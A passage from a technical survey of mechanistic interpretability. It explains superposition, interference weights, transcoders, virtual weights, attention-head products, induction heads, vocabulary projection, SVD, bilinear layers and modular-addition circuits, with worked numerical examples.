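Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The entry in row i and column j of WᵀW is the inner product of directions i and j, so it measures how strongly feature j affects the restored value of feature i. If the copying were perfect, WᵀW would have 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

Three features in two dimensions cannot achieve that, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. The best symmetrical compromise places three unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Every pair then has an inner product of −0.5, so WᵀW has the rows (1, −0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1). The map is meant to connect each feature only to its own copy, but six of its nine connections link different features. With the bias b at zero, it behaves as follows.

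| Input values of the three features | Sums before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the unintended connections do no harm, because they produce only negative sums, which the ReLU turns into zero. When two features are fully active, each halves the other's output, and a feature at 0.4 beside one at full strength has an output of zero. When all three are fully active, their directions cancel and the compressed vector is the same as when no features are active. Raising each bias to 0.5 would correct the outputs for two fully active features, but a single fully active feature would then have an output of 1.5 instead of 1.

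Whether overlap is a good choice depends on how often the features occur together. If each of the three is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third would lose the third on 100 inputs in 10,000. If each feature were on half the time, two or more would coincide on half of all inputs, and overlap would be a poor choice.

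Trained models make the same tradeoff. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the model represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. By the paper's criterion, features are in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse. In the triangle, both (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) map to zero, so no later computation can distinguish them.

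A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) repeats Elhage and colleagues' measure of crowding, which divides the number of dimensions by the sum of the squared weights in W. The triangle has two thirds of a dimension per feature, and five directions of length 1 in a plane would have 0.4. The formula is of limited use on a real network because nobody knows the features in advance.

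Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks noisily simulate much larger networks in which each feature has its own neuron, but wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They provisionally defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular. Their experiments showed that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that polysemantic neurons are then unavoidable.

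### Virtual weights, and why perfect features are not enough

If someone found the true features of a real network, the next step would be to calculate how strongly each feature affects each later one. When an earlier feature writes the vector d into the residual stream and a later one reads the stream through the vector e, the direct effect of the first on the second is the inner product of d and e, called a virtual weight. The network does not store this weight, which comes from multiplying the matrices that lie between the two components. It is the same on every input, and all the symmetries described above leave it unchanged, so it seems to be what someone needs to read logic from the weights.

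Every feature writes to and reads from the same few hundred or few thousand dimensions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, reinterprets the compression model as a tiny circuit that is meant to copy each feature. In the triangle, the nine entries of WᵀW are the circuit's virtual weights. A reader who knew all three features perfectly would still find a weight of −0.5 from feature 1 to feature 2, and might write down the rule "2, unless 1" even though the circuit was only meant to copy feature 2.

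No choice of directions would avoid this. Any table of virtual weights that passes through two dimensions is the product of a matrix with two columns and a matrix with two rows, so its rank is at most 2. The table for copying three features perfectly has rank 3. Similarly, with a million features and a stream of 768 dimensions, many useful tables of connections have too high a rank to fit. The network can only approximate them, and the errors appear as extra connections. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition and the extra connections interference weights.

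An interference weight can be defined in two ways. One definition is the difference between the observed virtual weights and the ideal weights the network would have if every feature had its own dimension. The other classes a single virtual weight as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. In the triangle, removing the −0.5 from feature 1 to feature 2 makes no difference when feature 2 is off and improves the copy when both are on, so by this test the weight is harmful, even though training produced it.

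Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starts and compared their virtual weights. The real connections were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. The real connections were also larger in that model, so a reader could have dropped the small weights. But when they trained the model to imitate a circuit more complicated than copying, real and interference weights overlapped in size. They describe the results as very preliminary. If real models resemble the second case, discarding small weights will delete parts of the logic and keep noise.

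Interference weights describe connections that can still affect the network's output. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to make mistakes. They think a reader concerned with what a model is trying to do can probably ignore interference weights, but say that this claim "warrants serious scrutiny".

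### Transcoders and global weights in circuit tracing

Computing virtual weights between real features requires finding the features first, and Anthropic's recent work mostly uses transcoders to do this. A transcoder is a separate network with one wide hidden layer, trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input while keeping almost all of its own hidden units at zero on any one input. These hidden units serve as the features and are usually easier to interpret than the MLP's neurons. Because the transcoder takes over the MLP's nonlinear step, the direct path through the residual stream from one feature to the next contains only matrix multiplications (apart from the stream's rescaling), so a reader can multiply the matrices together to get the virtual weights.

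Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained "cross-layer" transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model released in 2024. Each feature in these transcoders reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. These transcoders are approximations fitted to data. When the largest one for the 18-layer model replaced all of that model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. Even a transcoder that matched the MLPs' outputs perfectly on the training data might compute them differently.

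Most of *Circuit Tracing* deals with one prompt at a time. It draws a graph of the features active on that prompt, in which each direct connection through the stream is a virtual weight multiplied by the activation of the feature it starts from. Inactive features contribute nothing, so most interference never appears, but each graph explains only one prompt. Olah and colleagues later wrote that avoiding interference weights was much of the reason for this approach.

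Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the virtual weights directly, as "global weights" that hold for all prompts. They took a feature from the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games and listed its largest virtual weights. Many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. The team then reweighted each connection by how often and how strongly its two features were active together. If V is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, and aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations, the adjusted weight is

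V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) ÷ (average of aⱼ)

The adjusted weight between two features is zero if they never activate together, however large V is. After the adjustment, far more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

The adjustment has faults that its inventors point out. It can rank a tiny virtual weight near the top because the features it connects nearly always occur together. For example, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.5 if the first feature has an activation of 5 whenever the second is active. The ranking therefore partly reflects which features occur together in the text, not how the model connects them. Inhibition is a worse problem. If feature i reliably switches feature j off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero. A rule of the form "j, unless i" would therefore lose the weight that implements "unless".

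For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team removed interference by restricting the analysis to addition. They ran the 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, kept only the features active on at least ten of them, and read the unadjusted virtual weights between those features. Most of the connections made sense. For example, a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" feeds features for "the sum ends in 5". This comes close to a readable rule in a commercial model, but addition is an unusually easy case because a researcher can chart a feature's activation on every possible problem. The team had made many mistakes when labelling the same features from samples of ordinary text, such as taking the "6 and 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature.

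Both remedies use data to decide which weights count, which gives up part of the advantage of reading weights directly. A connection that looks inactive on a sample of text may still matter on an unusual input. Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant share of even the largest positive virtual weights in the 18-layer model joined features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens. They took this as a sign of interference but not proof, because the sample might have missed the tokens where those connections matter. They also found global connections "rather difficult to understand" outside narrow subjects such as arithmetic.

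### A one-layer model with 331 million virtual weights

To identify which virtual weights are interference, researchers need a model small enough to test them one at a time. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer on English text and computer code. It has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. They left out biases and the usual rescaling of the stream so that every path is a fixed product of matrices. A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP, and a correction term compensates for its errors.

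They then multiplied out every path between things that have a meaning: tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features and logits (the scores for each possible next token). The input side has 5,120 entries, one for each token in the vocabulary and each of 1,024 positions. These sizes determine the counts below.

| What one virtual weight connects | Number (millions) |
|---|---|
| An input token or position to a logit | 21.0 |
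| An input token or position to a feature | 21.0 |
| A feature to a logit | 16.8 |
| A token or position moved by an attention head to a logit | 83.9 |
| A token or position moved by an attention head to a feature | 83.9 |
| A pair of tokens or positions to the amount of attention between them | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of stored parameters. The expansion lists separately all the connections that must share parameters because they pass through the 256-dimensional stream, so it adds no information.

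The paper scores each virtual weight in two ways. **Effectiveness** estimates how much the model's predictions would change if the weight were gone, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads to the logit of token j, the formula is

½ × w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to token j. Suppose a weight of 2 comes from a token that appears 1% of the time. If p is 0.5 on those occasions, its effectiveness is 0.005. If p is only 0.0001, because other paths have already ruled token j out, its effectiveness is 0.000002. The same weight is 2,500 times less effective in the second case. The researchers estimated this for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens of text.

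**Helpfulness** is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. It is positive for a weight that improves the predictions and negative for one that worsens them, so it corresponds to the loss-based definition of interference. Measuring it takes a lot of compute, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and the average is reliable only over a great many tokens. Turner and colleagues therefore measured it mostly on samples of weights.

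The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a chemical messenger in the nervous system, which appears in capitals in titles in the training text. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Of the three main paths to the output, the direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

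In the direct path, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN", because other paths outweigh it. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts plausible continuations in capitals there, with "T" first and "E" second. Even someone who distrusts transcoders can accept this example, because both ends of the connection are tokens, whose meaning nobody disputes.

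The largest virtual weights are sometimes helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights are on pieces of Chinese characters. A feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, has some of its largest weights on Arabic script, and these are harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script weights down the list, but it leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

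In another example, researchers needed a model's activations as well as its weights to work out the logic of one feature, which fires strongly on newline characters in blocks of code. Its largest positive weights are from positions in the text, while the newline token has only a weak positive weight and other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights. The position inputs have little effect on when the feature fires, because what arrives directly and what arrives through attention nearly cancel out, leaving a roughly constant amount. The weights from newline and the other whitespace tokens have the most effect. Attention adds evidence that the text is code, at similar strength for newlines and other whitespace. Because of the negative weights, other whitespace needs more of this evidence to activate the feature, so in effect the feature fires on "code, and the current token is a newline".

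### What pruning left

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a small set of rules. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. The loss is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by about 0.07 nats, and that probability fell by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more at every level.

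The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the model's original parameter count. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly equal to that count, the model's predictions became much worse.

Even a better score than effectiveness would leave a reader with many weights to explain, because many of them are useful to the model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Chance alone could make nearly half of all weights positive, but the share was still in the tens of percent when counting only weights whose effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. The helpful effects in the sample added up to about 13 times the harmful ones. Most of the interference in this model has little effect.

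Helpfulness is very unevenly spread across the weights, which is somewhat encouraging. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping the most helpful 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. That is about 8 million weights, still nearly three times the number of parameters, and preserving 99% would take 13.6% of the weights. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once could have different effects. Nobody has built the reduced model, because finding the right 2.43% would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million weights.

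Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering in this basis does not give a sparse, readable model, and they suspect that no other score would do much better. They attribute this to using tokens and transcoder features as the units of description. Suppose a model has learned that tokens which end a word usually precede tokens which begin one. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, representing this rule takes a million helpful token-to-token weights, but only one connection if each kind is treated as a group. A basis with units such as languages or parts of speech might therefore need far fewer weights. Nobody has found such a basis for this model. The scores could help researchers recognise one, because nearly all the weights in a good basis would be ineffective or harmful, and a reader could discard them.

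The study's small scale limits its conclusions. A one-layer model has no chains of features feeding later features, and much of a larger model's interesting logic presumably lies in those chains. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, several transcoder features were polysemantic, and the attention heads probably were too, so some of the density may be due to imperfect tools. But the measurements are much harder to make on larger models. The 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku form hundreds of trillions of pairs, and Turner and colleagues say that their scores "do not scale nicely" to models of that class.

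Other researchers train networks with few connections, or split the weight matrices into simpler parts and read those instead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) takes the second approach. Turner and colleagues expect interference in such parts too, because the parts still pass information through the same crowded residual stream.

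## Reading products of weight matrices

A weight is interpretable when we know what the two things it connects represent. In image models, researchers have first identified what neurons represent and then read the weights between them. In transformers, where most neurons are hard to interpret, researchers multiply weight matrices together until the rows and columns of the product both correspond to tokens.

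### Weights between named neurons

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve neurons. To name a neuron, they generated an image that activates it as strongly as possible, collected the photographs that activate it most, and tested it on synthetic images. The names therefore came from running the network, partly on data. They read the weights of a connection after naming the neurons at both ends.

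InceptionV1 applies each neuron at every position in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. One 5 × 5 grid connects a simple curve detector to a more sophisticated one in the next layer with the same orientation. Its positive weights trace the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative, so the later neuron's activation rises when the earlier one detects pieces of curve all along that path. The grid from an early detector with the opposite orientation is negative along the same path. Together, the two grids implement the rule "small curves that follow this path, and none that bend the other way". The detectors for other orientations have rotated versions of the same grids, so understanding one detector explains most of how the others work.

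Some of the circuits resemble the threshold units of 1943. A car detector in a later layer draws on detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, with positive weights for windows at the top of its receptive field and for wheels at the bottom. Another circuit has two mirrored pathways for dog heads, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to either. The researchers tested a prediction from this reading by removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right.

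The car detector also shows a limit of this approach. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate car neuron. A reader who follows the weights forward therefore reaches neurons that don't each represent a single concept.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested the curve reading more strictly by writing the weights themselves. A short program set about 50,000 weights, for hundreds of neurons across five layers, using the team's description of the algorithm rather than the trained values. They then compared the two networks' activations on synthetic curves. The hand-made neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations, but handled colours and textures less well.

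The result shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect clean curves, but it can't rule out that the trained neurons also do other things. Olah and colleagues wrote that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights into the curve detectors, and that they had "only scratched the surface" of this one model.

### Query-key and output-value products

Attention heads in language models offer another way to read logic from weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs.

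Call a head's query, key, value and output matrices Q, K, V and O, and let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the score that decides how much position i attends to position j is

(Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

If aᵢⱼ is the resulting proportion of attention, the head adds to the stream at position i

the sum over j of aᵢⱼ (OV) xⱼ

The four matrices therefore appear only in two products. QᵀK determines where the head attends, and OV determines what it adds once it attends there.

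The separate matrices have no meaning of their own. If we replace Q with RᵀQ and K with R⁻¹K, for any invertible matrix R, the product becomes QᵀRR⁻¹K, which equals QᵀK. Every score stays the same, although every entry of Q and K may have changed. For example, a query (2, 3) and a key (1, 4) give a score of 2 + 12 = 14. If R multiplies the first query entry by 10 and halves the second, the query becomes (20, 1.5), the key becomes (0.1, 8), and the score is still 2 + 12. The same argument applies to O and V.

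Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position before the model compares them. This complicates reading the query-key product, because there is a different product for each distance between two tokens. An inserted matrix also cancels only if it commutes with the rotations. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by using a different position scheme.

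Both products still start and end in the residual stream, whose entries have no labels. In the first layer, a reader can relate them to tokens by multiplying by E, which holds the token vectors as columns, and the unembedding matrix U. The resulting matrices, EᵀQᵀKE and UOVE, each have one entry for every pair of tokens. An entry of EᵀQᵀKE gives the attention score between the two tokens, and an entry of UOVE gives the amount by which attending to one token raises the logit of the other. Once the attention proportions are fixed, the output of a one-layer model is exactly the sum of the direct path UE and each head's UOVE term weighted by those proportions.

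Elhage and colleagues read the entries as rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, raise the score of C". One head had learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The query-key product links "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", and the output-value product links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". The head doesn't connect "in" with "mind" in particular, so it must also raise the score of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", a systematic mistake that would look odd without the weights to explain it.

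With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Some large entries will be interference weights. Scores for different current tokens aren't comparable, because attention depends only on how a score compares with others for the same current token. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the one-layer model to that of someone who knows what it means to query a large database. They no longer found the algorithm mysterious, but it contained too much to keep in mind.

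### Copying and induction heads

Copying is the easiest behaviour to summarise from the expanded matrices. A head copies if attending to a token raises that same token's logit, which makes the diagonal of UOVE positive. Elhage and colleagues preferred eigenvalues to the diagonal, because a head may copy a group of tokens, such as plural words, without favouring the exact token it attends to. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M with eigenvalue λ if Mv = λv. If M is UOVE and λ is positive, the mixture of tokens represented by v raises the logits of that same mixture.

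With two tokens, a head whose matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) copies, since each token raises its own score by 3 and the other's by 1. The eigenvalues are 4 and 2. If the rows are swapped, the head mostly promotes the other token, and the eigenvalues become 4 and −2. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, and manual inspection of their matrices' largest entries also indicated that they were copying.

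The eigenvalue test isn't conclusive, because positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. They add up to the same total as the diagonal entries, which give each token's effect on its own score, but individual entries can still be negative. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (5, 6) has eigenvalues 1 and 4, yet the first token lowers its own score.

Two-layer models contain a more powerful mechanism, the induction head. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", which the model splits into "Durs" and "ley", and "Durs" then appears again. An induction head at the second "Durs" attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token. It relies on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and so, at the position of "ley", writes a record of "Durs" into the stream. The induction head, in the second layer, forms its keys from that record, so its query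 at the new "Durs" matches the key at "ley". Its output-value product then copies "ley".

Each part of this account corresponds to a property of the weights that a reader can check. In the properties below, the subscript 1 refers to the earlier head and 2 to the later one.

1. The later head's keys draw on the earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues measured this as ‖Q₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁‖ ÷ (‖Q₂ᵀK₂‖ × ‖O₁V₁‖), where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and subtracted the value expected for random matrices.
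2. The later head matches equal tokens, so EᵀQ₂ᵀK₂O₁V₁E has mostly positive eigenvalues.
3. The later head copies what it attends to, so UO₂V₂E has mostly positive eigenvalues.

The earlier head must also attend to the previous token, which can be checked by multiplying QᵀK by the position vectors. Elhage and colleagues instead observed this in the head's attention on text. They had identified the induction heads by the first property, and a large value there doesn't require the eigenvalues in the second and third to be positive. But all the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both. The researchers then ran the model on a string of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

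The published analysis contained an error because a bug in the team's software rearranged the matrices when computing the first measure, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for norms. The faulty formula happened to give high values for induction heads and low values for every other kind of interaction, so the model looked simpler than it was. In the corrected chart, the main connection remained, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Other researchers have since reproduced the general results on induction heads. Elhage and colleagues also reported that large language models form many induction heads from the same two-head arrangement, though their full reading of the weights covered only models with one or two layers.

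Reading weights one head at a time misses computations that several heads share. One head may show no connection between two tokens because another head already provides it. Two heads in different layers can also act together as a "virtual" head, in which the second moves what the first has moved and the combined weights are the product O₂V₂O₁V₁. Virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model. GPT-2 small, with 12 heads in each of 12 layers, has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting longer chains. Some later work on splitting weights into learned components finds attention behaviours spread over several heads.

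Normalisation is a smaller obstacle. Most of the operation is linear, so a reader can fold it into the neighbouring matrices, except for the division by the size of the stream vector, which varies with the input. This division rescales a whole path by a positive number, so it doesn't change the path's signs or relative sizes. But paths that pass through different layers are rescaled by different factors, so a reader can't compare those paths from the weights alone.

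The method does not work across MLPs because they are nonlinear. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues point out that less than the remaining third is readable, since many attention heads take MLP outputs as input.

### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

We can still inspect the matrices on either side of an MLP's nonlinearity. A neuron's outgoing weights form a vector in the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix turns this vector into a score for each token. Suppose three tokens have the unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "good", (0.8, 0.6) for "great" and (−1, 0) for "awful". A neuron with the outgoing weights (2, 1) gives them scores of 2, 2.2 and −2, so a reader would conclude that it promotes praise. Mor Geva and colleagues showed in 2022 that such lists of scores are often interpretable in real models.

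Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea to all of a transformer's weight matrices. For a neuron's incoming weights k and a stream vector x, they start from an identity. If E′ is a matrix for which EE′ = I, then

x · k = xᵀEE′k = (Eᵀx) · (E′k)

The left side compares two vectors in the unnamed stream, and the right side compares two lists of token scores. In practice they replace E′ with Eᵀ, although EEᵀ isn't the identity. Nobody can read a list of 50,000 scores, and with E′ the top few entries represent the vector poorly. The resulting lists are approximate and show which tokens a weight vector resembles. For attention heads, the approximate formulas are EᵀQᵀKE and EᵀOVE. In GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, these are the products that Elhage and colleagues read in the first layer, now applied at every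 layer.

The method requires only weights, and Dar and colleagues applied it mainly to GPT-2 medium. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge film reviews and projected the changes in its weights, they got words that express opinions of films. They also projected the weights of two BERT models (an earlier kind of transformer) that differed only in their random starting points, and found that each layer of one matched the same layer of the other. Finally, they used the two vocabularies to transfer a trained review classifier into a model that had never learned the task. In 30% of cases, the resulting model classified reviews with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. These tests confirm that the projection preserves information that different models share, but they do not check whether a particular neuron does what its top tokens suggest.

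Applying the unembedding in the middle of a network assumes that the residual stream already uses the output's directions there. Later components may read a direction from an early layer quite differently before it reaches the output.

### Singular value decomposition

A reader can also skip the neurons and ask which directions a matrix reads from and writes to. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix W into a sum

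W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the amount of direction v in the input, multiplies it by the strength σ, and outputs the result along direction u. The v's are mutually perpendicular, and so are the u's. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has four positive entries, which look like four separate connections, but its decomposition has only two terms. One triples the part the two inputs have in common, and the other leaves their difference unchanged. Unless two strengths are equal, the u and v in each term are unique up to flipping both signs, and this avoids the arbitrariness that makes Q and K meaningless.

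In a 2022 forum post, Beren Millidge and Sid Black reported that singular directions of transformer matrices, projected onto the vocabulary, often yield recognisable groups of tokens. But singular directions are perpendicular to one another, which makes them a poor match for superposition. A matrix that handles thousands of overlapping features in a 768-dimensional stream has at most 768 pairs of singular directions, so most pairs must mix features.

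In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026), who both work for the company Aquin Labs, tested their own method on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 26 layers. The method cuts each matrix into blocks of input columns, usually 512 wide, and keeps the two strongest singular terms of each block. They examined seven matrices per layer, and all 182 passed.

The main criterion for passing is what they call energy lift. If h is the vector that the matrix writes on a given token, the lift of a direction u is

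average of (h · u)² ÷ ‖h‖², minus the same average for a random direction

This is the share of the matrix's output that lies along u, measured on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. The blocks' directions need a lift of only 0.005, half a percent of the output, to beat the random baseline, and for some matrices only 0.002. Manvi and Tajreen themselves write that "energy lift is not human meaning". A high lift means that the model often writes in that direction, but it doesn't indicate what the direction stands for.

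They also report a much higher lift for directions from blocks than for directions from the whole matrix. For the first layer's MLP output matrix, the lifts are 0.126 and 0.012. Much of this gap may be an artefact. At the default settings, that matrix has 18 blocks, which give 36 directions. The whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so their shares of any output add up to at most 1, and their average share can't exceed 1/36, or 0.028. Directions from different blocks can nearly coincide, and the test then counts the same output repeatedly. If the reported scores are averages over the 36 directions, as they appear to be, a score of 0.126 requires such overlap.

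Other choices made passing easier. The software tried several block sizes and kept the best passing result. The raw weights of two of the seven matrices failed, so Manvi and Tajreen replaced them with versions that incorporate average activations or a regression fitted to data. These replacements account for 52 of the 182 passes.

The most useful experiment in the preprint in effect tests vocabulary projection. Manvi and Tajreen added a direction to the residual stream, recorded how every token's logit changed, and compared the changes with the scores the projection predicts. For directions from the MLP output matrices, the rank correlation was about 0.91 in the last layer, between 0.14 and 0.54 in layers 9 to 17, and roughly zero (−0.03 to 0.07) in the first six. A token list is therefore a good guide to what a direction does if the direction comes from a late layer, but nearly worthless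 if it comes from an early MLP. Passing the experiment required only a correlation of 0.05, or an overlap of 0.05 between the top 20 tokens, which two shared tokens satisfy. The first six layers were exempt, which Manvi and Tajreen justify by the results even though they call the suite pre-registered.

### Bilinear layers

None of these methods traces the logic from an MLP's input to its output, because that logic depends on the nonlinear step between the MLP's two weight matrices, as it does in the XOR networks. One response is to build networks with a nonlinearity that can be analyzed algebraically.

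A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each hidden unit and multiplies them together. If a unit has the weight vectors g and h, its activation is

(g · x)(h · x) = xᵀ(ghᵀ)x

so a matrix of pairwise interactions, ghᵀ, describes it completely. To explain one output, a reader adds up these matrices over all the hidden units, each multiplied by its weight to that output. The total, M, may be unsymmetrical, but xᵀMx doesn't change if M is replaced with the average of M and its transpose. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with real eigenvalues, and the output is then

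xᵀMx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis on this formula, which is exact and has no terms that combine different eigenvectors.

Eigendecomposition can recover XOR from units that don't compute it on their own. Suppose one hidden unit computes a × (a − 2b), another computes b × b, and the output adds them. Their interaction matrices sum to a matrix with rows (1, −2) and (0, 1), whose symmetric version has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The symmetric matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, 2, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. The output is therefore (a − b)², which is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

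Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer to classify handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. A strong negative eigenvector responds to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have its stroke. All but a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were negligible, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs. In networks trained without added noise, some of them concentrated on stray pixels near the edges of the image, so the researchers could see overfitting in the weights. An earlier paper on this approach, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), likewise found that noisy training and weight decay, which penalises large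 weights, made the features easier to interpret.

Pearce and colleagues tested their method on a puzzle with a known answer, taken from an interpretability competition. Solvers must work out the rule a network uses to label images, which is to answer "true" if an image closely resembles a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. An earlier solution had needed the training images and a hint. In the bilinear version, one eigenvalue was large and positive and the rest were close to zero. Its eigenvector measured similarity to the target picture, and because the network squares this similarity, the negative also scores high. This is among the clearest cases of reading a rule from learned weights without data. However, Pearce and colleagues had to train a new network, because the analysis doesn't work on the architecture used in the competition.

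The same restriction applies to language models, since a bilinear layer has to be there from the start of training. Using one seems to reduce performance only a little. In the paper's experiments, bilinear transformers matched the loss of the usual design when trained for the same time and had slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. In a small language model, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next token when the current token is "not". To find it, they had to describe the layer's inputs and outputs using features learned from the model's activations, so this reading did depend on data.

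Depth also remains a problem, because each added bilinear layer doubles the degree of the function. One layer is a quadratic function of its input, and two in a row are a fourth-degree function. The eigenvector formula explains only one layer at a time, and researchers have to use other methods to identify what that layer's inputs and outputs represent.

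## Converting trained networks into programs

The strictest test of an interpretation of a network's weights is to write it as code or a formula, run it, and compare its outputs with the network's. Researchers have done this for small networks trained on tasks such as arithmetic, sorting and counting.

### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count restarts after 12. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113, a task with only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Its aim was to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones.

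The embedding matrix has one vector for each of the 113 numbers, and its entries look like noise. Nanda and colleagues applied a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, and found that a few frequencies account for nearly all of the matrix. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers according to the identities

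cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and the output weights give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b. Sums of 113 or more wrap around, because a full turn of the circle returns to the same angle.

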